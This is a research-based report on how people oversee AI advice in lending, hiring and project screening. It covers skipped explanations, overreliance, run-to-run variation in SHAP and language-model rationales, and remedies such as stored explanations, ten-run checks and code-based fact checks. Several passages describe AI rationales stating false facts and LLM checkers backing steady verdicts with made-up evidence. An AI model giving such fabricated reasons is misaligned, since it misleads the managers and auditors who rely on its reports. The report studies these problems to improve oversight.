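At MIT Solve, participants in the rationale condition were shown the explanation. In many systems, users have to click to see it, and Alex Chan of Harvard Business School found that they often don't. *Explanations on Mute*, the HBS AI Institute's summary of the December 2025 working paper, describes two experiments.

In the main study, participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI system had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option.

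Some participants earned a bigger bonus if the borrower repaid, which aligned their interests with the lender's. They were more likely than others to look at the risk score and to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew the explanation might involve race or gender. In one condition that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay didn't depend on repayment. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the gap almost disappeared. This suggests that participants were avoiding the discovery that a profitable choice might be discriminatory, rather than extra reading.

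The second experiment removed the question of fairness. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They stated how much they would pay for an explanation of whether this gap was the reason. They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent that time studying full-time for a professional certificate.

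This news made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had reason to distrust the label if the gap had caused it, but the certificate gave them no reason to ignore the warning if something else had. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7%.

Chan's participants played loan officers, so the experiment doesn't show how often practising lenders skip explanations. If bank staff also opened only 45% of explanations, most would go unread, and managers could not react to variation in them. If two colleagues handled the same application and each independently opened an explanation 45% of the time, both would read one in only about 20% of cases.

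Reasons that change between runs would probably make it harder for a manager to combine an explanation with what she knows about the applicant, but Chan's experiment did not test this.

### Colleagues who receive different reasons

In an organisation, several people may see advice on the same case. At MIT Solve, two screeners normally assess each submission separately and meet only if they disagree. Lane and colleagues tested individual decisions, but their figures allow a rough estimate of what pairs would do when GPT-4 recommends rejection on a subjective criterion:

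| What both screeners see | Both reject | They disagree and meet | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Recommendation alone | 19% | 49% | 31% |
| Recommendation and rationale | 31% | 49% | 20% |

The estimate treats the two screeners as independent and assumes that every submission in this group is equally likely to be rejected. With rationales, for example, each screener rejects 55.5% of the time, so both would reject about 31% of the time (0.555²). Real submissions vary in quality, so pairs of screeners would agree more often than this. Even so, rationales would probably increase the share of projects that Solve rejects without discussion.

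The system could instead write a new rationale for each screener. One might read that the project has no clear plan for reaching patients, and the other that its budget is unrealistic. If both reject the project, they never meet, so neither learns that they saw different reasons. Anyone who later reads the file may mistake the two reasons for independent judgements, although both came from the same model. If the screeners disagree, they will meet and probably notice the difference, but by then each will be defending a decision. No study has measured how noticing the difference affects the final decision.

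### Decisions that need a justification later

A manager may have to explain her decision to an applicant, an auditor or a court. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), a Spanish version of an article on Chan's research, gives an example from lending. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders that they must give borrowers specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even when AI contributed to the decision.

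A lending manager who has seen two different reasons for the same recommendation must decide what to put in the letter. If she picks the reason that is easier to defend, the letter may name a factor that had little to do with the recommendation. This can also happen when a manager has seen only one reason, but she would not know there was a risk.

In *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve describes exploring whether AI-generated rationales could serve as feedback to applicants and concludes that it isn't ready to use them this way with confidence.

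Having to justify a decision could reduce a manager's overreliance by making her check the facts before she signs, or it could make her more willing to accept a recommendation that comes with a paragraph she can copy into the file. Recommendations to reject a project may be particularly easy to accept because, as Okoone reports from the Solve research, rejection keeps things as they are and protects the evaluator from blame for backing a failure. If the reasons varied between runs and a manager kept a record of every run, an auditor could ask why she had ignored one of them. These effects are plausible, but the experiments at Solve and the fashion company did not measure them.

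### Feedback that arrives late or not at all

People can learn to rely on a system appropriately if they find out when it was wrong, but organisations often see only some of its mistakes. At Solve, an outside judge reads the projects that advance and can report weak ones. Nobody assesses rejected projects further, so screeners are least likely to discover that they rejected a strong project, which is the mistake that rationales made more common.

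Lenders have the same problem with refused applicants. Stock allocation gives faster feedback, though it is also incomplete. A shop can see which handbags did not sell, but it may not record customers who leave because the shelf is empty.

Managers who learn less about outcomes may give more weight to whether the system's explanations stay the same, though this is an inference.

### Who benefits from checking

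Checking an AI system takes a manager's time but saves her employer money, so the employer may have to pay her to do it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how organisations can pay people to oversee AI. They argue that motivating people to check a system becomes harder and more expensive as the system becomes more reliable, because its failures are rare and unpredictable but can still be costly.

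Suppose a bank pays a manager a bonus for each error she finds in loan recommendations. Checking a recommendation takes effort she values at £20 and reveals half of all errors. She will check one only if her expected bonus for doing so is more than £20.

If 20% of recommendations are wrong, a bonus just over £200 is enough, because 0.2 × 0.5 × £200 is £20. If only 1% are wrong, the bonus must exceed £4,000. These invented numbers illustrate why managers may check less when their bank has a better system.

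The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* discusses the risk that people who work with a capable AI system lose the attention and skills they need to oversee it. It relates this risk to *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment on HR recruiters.

Running a case twice is also a form of checking, so the same calculation applies. A manager whose targets depend on how many applications she processes has little reason to run one again, so she will seldom see an explanation change. If she does, she must spend more time finding out why. She could avoid this by accepting the recommendation anyway, or by rejecting it if a refusal is easier to defend than an approval. Whether instability leads to overreliance or underreliance might therefore depend on her incentives, but no experiment has varied both the stability of explanations and the way decision-makers are paid.

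## What organisations can do about varying explanations

A bank can stop an explanation from changing by saving the first one, which costs almost nothing. It can also measure how much the reasons vary, show managers the variation, change how they use the advice, or give them something other than a written rationale. No researchers have tested these remedies on people whose AI system gave different reasons between runs, so the evidence comes from experiments on related problems.

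### Fixing the seed or storing the first explanation

A technician can fix the background records and the random seed of a SHAP explanation so that every run gives the same scores. A language model's output can vary even at temperature zero, so storing the text of a rationale is more dependable than trying to reproduce it, and colleagues who open the same file will read the same reason. If the bank also records the model version, the settings and the exact input, an auditor can find out what the manager saw and how the system produced it.

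Setting a seed doesn't always stop the scores from changing between runs. In the software that Hwang and colleagues used, the seed for Kernel SHAP's choice of groups had no effect when Kernel SHAP tested only some of the groups. A technician should therefore rerun a few cases to check that the scores stay the same.

Even when a fixed seed works, it only selects one of several possible explanations, without making that explanation more accurate. The bank has no reason to think it is the best one.

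Using the FT-Transformer and random background records, Hwang and colleagues averaged the size of each factor's score over five runs to find the leading factor in each case. A single run put that factor first about 96–97% of the time on the German Credit and Diabetes datasets, but only 70.2% of the time on Give Me Some Credit. A lender that stored one run per applicant in Give Me Some Credit would have recorded a different leading factor from the five-run average for about 30% of them, and every later rerun would have repeated it.

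With a fixed seed, a manager who reruns a case can no longer discover that the reasons are unstable. Shergadwala makes a similar argument about language models that check other models' work. If a checker's verdicts flip, people at least get a warning, whereas steady verdicts supported by made-up evidence leave a misleading audit trail. Someone could also try several seeds and keep the one that produces the most defensible reasons. The bank can prevent this by choosing the seed before anyone sees an explanation.

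Reducing the variation itself is better, either by using more background records or by averaging several runs. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, selecting background records to resemble the full data reduced the share of paired runs with different leading factors from 42.9% to 32.0%. K-Means backgrounds also made explanations steadier, but often moved them further from the full data. The main drawback is computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases once, or roughly 10 seconds per case. Averaging ten runs would take over a minute and a half per applicant, which is acceptable for a loan but too slow for a system that must answer immediately.

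A stable explanation can still lead people to rely on the system too much. The rationales at MIT Solve never changed, yet they increased compliance.

### A ten-run check before deployment

Before a bank decides whether to fix anything, it can run a sample of past applications several times each and score the recommendations and the reasons separately. Suppose ten runs of one application give these results:

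| Recommendation | Main reason | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Existing debt | 5 |
| Refuse | Short time in job | 3 |
| Refuse | Missed payment | 1 |
| Approve | Steady income | 1 |

Each score is the share of runs in the largest group, and the score for reasons covers only the runs that recommended refusal:

- recommendation agreement = 9 ÷ 10 = 90%
- reason agreement = 5 ÷ 9 = 56%

A tester should then compare the reasons with the application. Suppose the application confirms the debt and the short time in the job, but the applicant has never missed a payment. One of the ten runs has given a false reason, which is more serious than switching between two true ones. The run that recommended approval also needs attention, because a manager who happened to get it would have received the opposite advice.

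Shergadwala's results suggest that ten runs are usually enough for a first check. He calculated reasoning stability for 30 questions about HR documents, using groups of 5 to 30 runs and all 90 runs. For 24 of the questions, the score from ten runs was within 5 percentage points of the score from all 90. The largest gap was 17 points.

Those scores are averages over many documents, and the result for a single application is much less certain. If the system would approve an applicant in 10% of runs, there is still a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten runs would recommend refusal. The bank therefore needs to test a reasonable number of applications. Running 200 applications ten times each would take between five and six hours of computing at 10 seconds per SHAP explanation. Rationales take more staff time, because someone has to decide which ones give the same reason.

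The bank also has to choose a threshold. It might require the same recommendation in at least nine of ten runs for 95% of cases, the same main reason in at least seven of ten for 80% of cases, and no false facts. These numbers are only examples. Hwang and colleagues compare the variation in SHAP explanations with that of randomly generated ones, but they caution that variation above such a benchmark does not prove practical harm.

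The bank can set its threshold better by using past cases with known outcomes, which show whether the reasons changed more often when the recommendation was wrong. Even if they didn't, whether the reasons agree between runs still matters for what the bank tells applicants. The bank should repeat the check whenever the supplier updates the model. It could also reword the questions, as in the tests of epistemic warrant.

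Setting a target for how often reasons agree between runs could make explanations worse. Shergadwala found that the judges' reasons were steadier when a broad assertion was enough than when they had to pick out particular words. Reasoning stability was 76% when they assessed whether a review avoided corporate jargon, but 47% when they assessed whether it avoided absolute terms such as "always". A lending system that wrote "overall credit profile" every time would score 100%, but a manager would have nothing specific to check. The bank can avoid rewarding such vague reasons by counting only those that name an item in the application.

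### Showing managers the variation

Hwang and colleagues argue against presenting a single SHAP run as if it were the only explanation, and recommend summarising several. They leave how to communicate the variation to non-experts for future research. A bank could show several complete explanations, or one line such as "Refuse in 9 of 10 runs; main reason: existing debt (5), short time in job (3), missed payment (1, not in the record)".

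Complete explanations take longer to read. If each takes a minute and a manager handles 40 applications a day, three explanations instead of one would add 80 minutes to her day. The one-line summary takes a few seconds, but it leaves out details she might need, such as the size of the debt.

She could also misread the numbers. Debt was the main reason in five of the nine refusals, but that doesn't mean it accounted for 56% of the decision, because a factor can come first in every run by a tiny margin. The nine refusals also aren't nine independent opinions, since they all come from the same model.

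The summary might lead her to check both the debt and the employment record, whereas a single explanation would have led her to check only one. It might also make her distrust a sound recommendation. When Lee and colleagues showed participants conflicting answers, the participants switched to the AI's answer less often, whether it was right or wrong. Changing only the reasons may have a weaker effect, but nobody has measured it. If the system is usually right, rejecting more of its recommendations at random would lead to more wrong decisions.

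A bank could limit this risk by flagging only changed recommendations and contradictory facts. It could list compatible reasons together, such as "existing debt and a short time in the job". A technician could then change the inputs one at a time and rerun the case to see whether either problem alone would lead to a refusal, which is more useful to the manager than a count of runs.

### Asking managers to decide first

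Another option is to leave the explanations as they are and have the manager record her own decision before she sees the advice. This is supposed to make her think for herself, and it gives the bank evidence of what she thought. In the experiment on predicting which students would drop out, Spillner and colleagues showed 152 participants the AI's prediction straight away and asked the other 146 to answer before seeing it. About half of each group also saw the three factors that best fitted the prediction.

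Participants who answered first had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting a wrong prediction, which would raise an acceptance rate of 50% to about 61%. The explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people were more open to the AI's prediction after putting effort into their own answer.

The ratings followed a different pattern. The order had no overall effect on trust, but it changed the effect of the explanations (average trust out of 5):

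| | Prediction shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Participants who answered before seeing an explanation accepted more wrong advice. A bank that looked only at the ratings might miss this and conclude that its managers should answer first.

Other studies conflict on the effect of answering first. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which veterinary radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with an AI system, and a contrary result from Buçinca and colleagues. Mistakes in the student task also had no real consequences. The extra step added little time, with participants who answered first taking an average of 16.4 minutes to complete the whole study, compared with 13.8 for the others.

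Spillner and colleagues recommend that organisations ask staff to answer before seeing the AI's advice mainly while designing a system, to learn where staff and AI make different mistakes. For everyday use, they think showing the advice immediately may be better. A bank could follow this by having managers answer first during a trial, then comparing how often they accept wrong recommendations when they answer first and when they see the advice immediately.

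### Adapting explanations to the manager's trust

*Adjust for Trust* tested choosing the explanation according to how much each person trusted the system at that moment. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 fictional patients. On each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust from 0 to 10.

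Before trying any remedy, the researchers confirmed that trust affected how people used the next piece of advice. When doctors' first answer differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The remedy was to show an argument for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Across the three versions of the experiment, the supporting arguments reduced underreliance at low trust by 13–31%, and the reasons for doubt reduced overreliance at high trust by 10–23%. Showing these explanations all the time was less effective, and constant supporting arguments made the doctors' decisions less accurate. The researchers suspect that people lost faith in the arguments after seeing too many misleading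 ones.

In the last experiment, they used the variation between runs to produce the explanations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, generated ten answers to each science question, each with a rationale. The most common answer became the recommendation. People with low trust saw one of the rationales for it, and people with high trust saw a rationale for the other answer if any run had produced one. The study compared 30 people who received these explanations with 30 who received none:

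| | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In the ten-run loan example, a manager with high trust would see the one rationale for approval. If all ten runs had wrongly recommended refusal, the system would have no opposing rationale to show her. Opposing rationales are therefore least available for errors that the model repeats in every run.

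The researchers also tested pauses without any explanation. When participants' trust was high, making them wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced overreliance. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking", shown when trust was low, did not reduce underreliance. A pause is easy to add and doesn't depend on the quality of a rationale, but managers with targets to meet may resent it.

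A lender would struggle to copy the full method. Participants learned the right answer after every case, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Participants also had to keep rating their trust, and a manager who wanted fewer objections could report less of it. The researchers' estimates of trust from people's earlier decisions and results were not accurate enough to identify reliably when it was high or low. *Adjust for Trust* also warns that a company could use such a system to manipulate people, and recommends telling them that the system tracks their trust.

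### Disclosing the system's limits

A bank could instead warn its managers during training that the reasons may change. In the skin-lesion study, Ventura and colleagues tested a related warning on 418 people in the UK. One group received no example predictions. Three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fifth saw both kinds and a warning that small changes to a photograph could greatly alter the prediction.

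The warned group trusted individual predictions more than the group that saw no examples, with average scores of about 73 and 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference remained after adjustment for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI. After the same adjustment, the two groups no longer differed significantly in their trust in the system as a whole.

The higher ratings may have come at least partly from the examples rather than the warning, because the warned group did not differ significantly in trust from the group that saw both kinds of example without the warning. Ventura and colleagues found only inconsistent evidence that the warning brought ratings closer to the system's performance, and ratings did not become more accurate over the 15 images. The images people saw explained more of the differences than what they had learned beforehand.

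Participants only gave ratings and never accepted or rejected a recommendation, so the higher trust could have led to less underreliance, more overreliance or neither. A bank that warns its managers about changing reasons should therefore also track how often they follow right and wrong advice.

### Prompting managers to reflect

Software can also ask the manager questions about the advice. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six decision aids in an experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes. They assigned 18 people to each aid. Every participant answered 20 questions alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion and their assigned aid.

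People needed help to recognise bad suggestions. Participants were about as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one when the AI was wrong (46% of the time) as they were to correct a wrong answer when the AI was right (42%).

In a study by Chen and colleagues, displaying the AI's confidence improved people's accuracy. Questions written by the AI to encourage reflection didn't significantly improve it, and neither did asking people to state their own confidence. Chen and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether written or visual explanations helped. The study tested each aid on only 18 people, so it could have missed moderate benefits. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that asking "Have you considered other reasons?" will improve its managers' decisions, especially if answering takes time on every application.

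### Replacing the rationale with facts managers can check

If a rationale persuades managers without improving their decisions, as at MIT Solve, the bank could leave it out. But a lending manager who sees only "refuse" has no indication of what to check and no draft reason to give the applicant. As a compromise, the bank could show her the rationale only after she has recorded her decision and her own reasons. This would prevent her from copying the system's first reason into the file without thinking, though no study has tested this order.

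Organisations can also show evidence instead of an argument. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Lending software could similarly link "existing debt" to the relevant line of the credit record, so that the manager could check it in seconds.

Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can verify exactly, such as word counts, file formats and required phrases, and keeping language models for matters such as tone. For example, to find out whether a review mentions a certain project, a company should search for the project's name instead of asking a model.

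A lender could similarly calculate the debt-to-income ratio and count the missed payments in code. If an applicant owes £18,000 and earns £30,000, the ratio is 0.6 in every run. Code could also have caught the false missed payment in the ten-run example by comparing the rationale with the credit record. The code needs the record because an explanation that doesn't mention a default could mean either that there was none or that the model overlooked it.

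An explanation can be misleading even when its facts are correct. A language model could receive the correct debt ratio and employment dates every time, yet call the debt decisive in one run and the job decisive in the next. The precise figures might make the manager more confident in whichever reason she sees. Code can confirm that a stated fact is true, but not that it influenced the recommendation. Shergadwala did not test the proposed combination of code and language models, or its effect on the people who use it.

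### Legal duties in the European Union

Lenders and employers in the European Union (EU) may not be allowed to drop explanations altogether. The EU's AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Systems that rank suppliers or projects are not normally in this category.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The right applies if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation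 must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties, so a lender should take legal advice before assuming that the delay covers it.

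Neither article requires a system to give the same explanation in every run. But if a bank's ten-run check found that the system's reasons were unstable, the bank would arguably have to tell its managers, since they can't interpret an explanation correctly if they think it is the only one the system could have given. Article 86 also concerns the organisation's decision, not just the system's advice. If a manager refuses a loan because of the applicant's debt, the bank needs a record of her reason as well as the system's.
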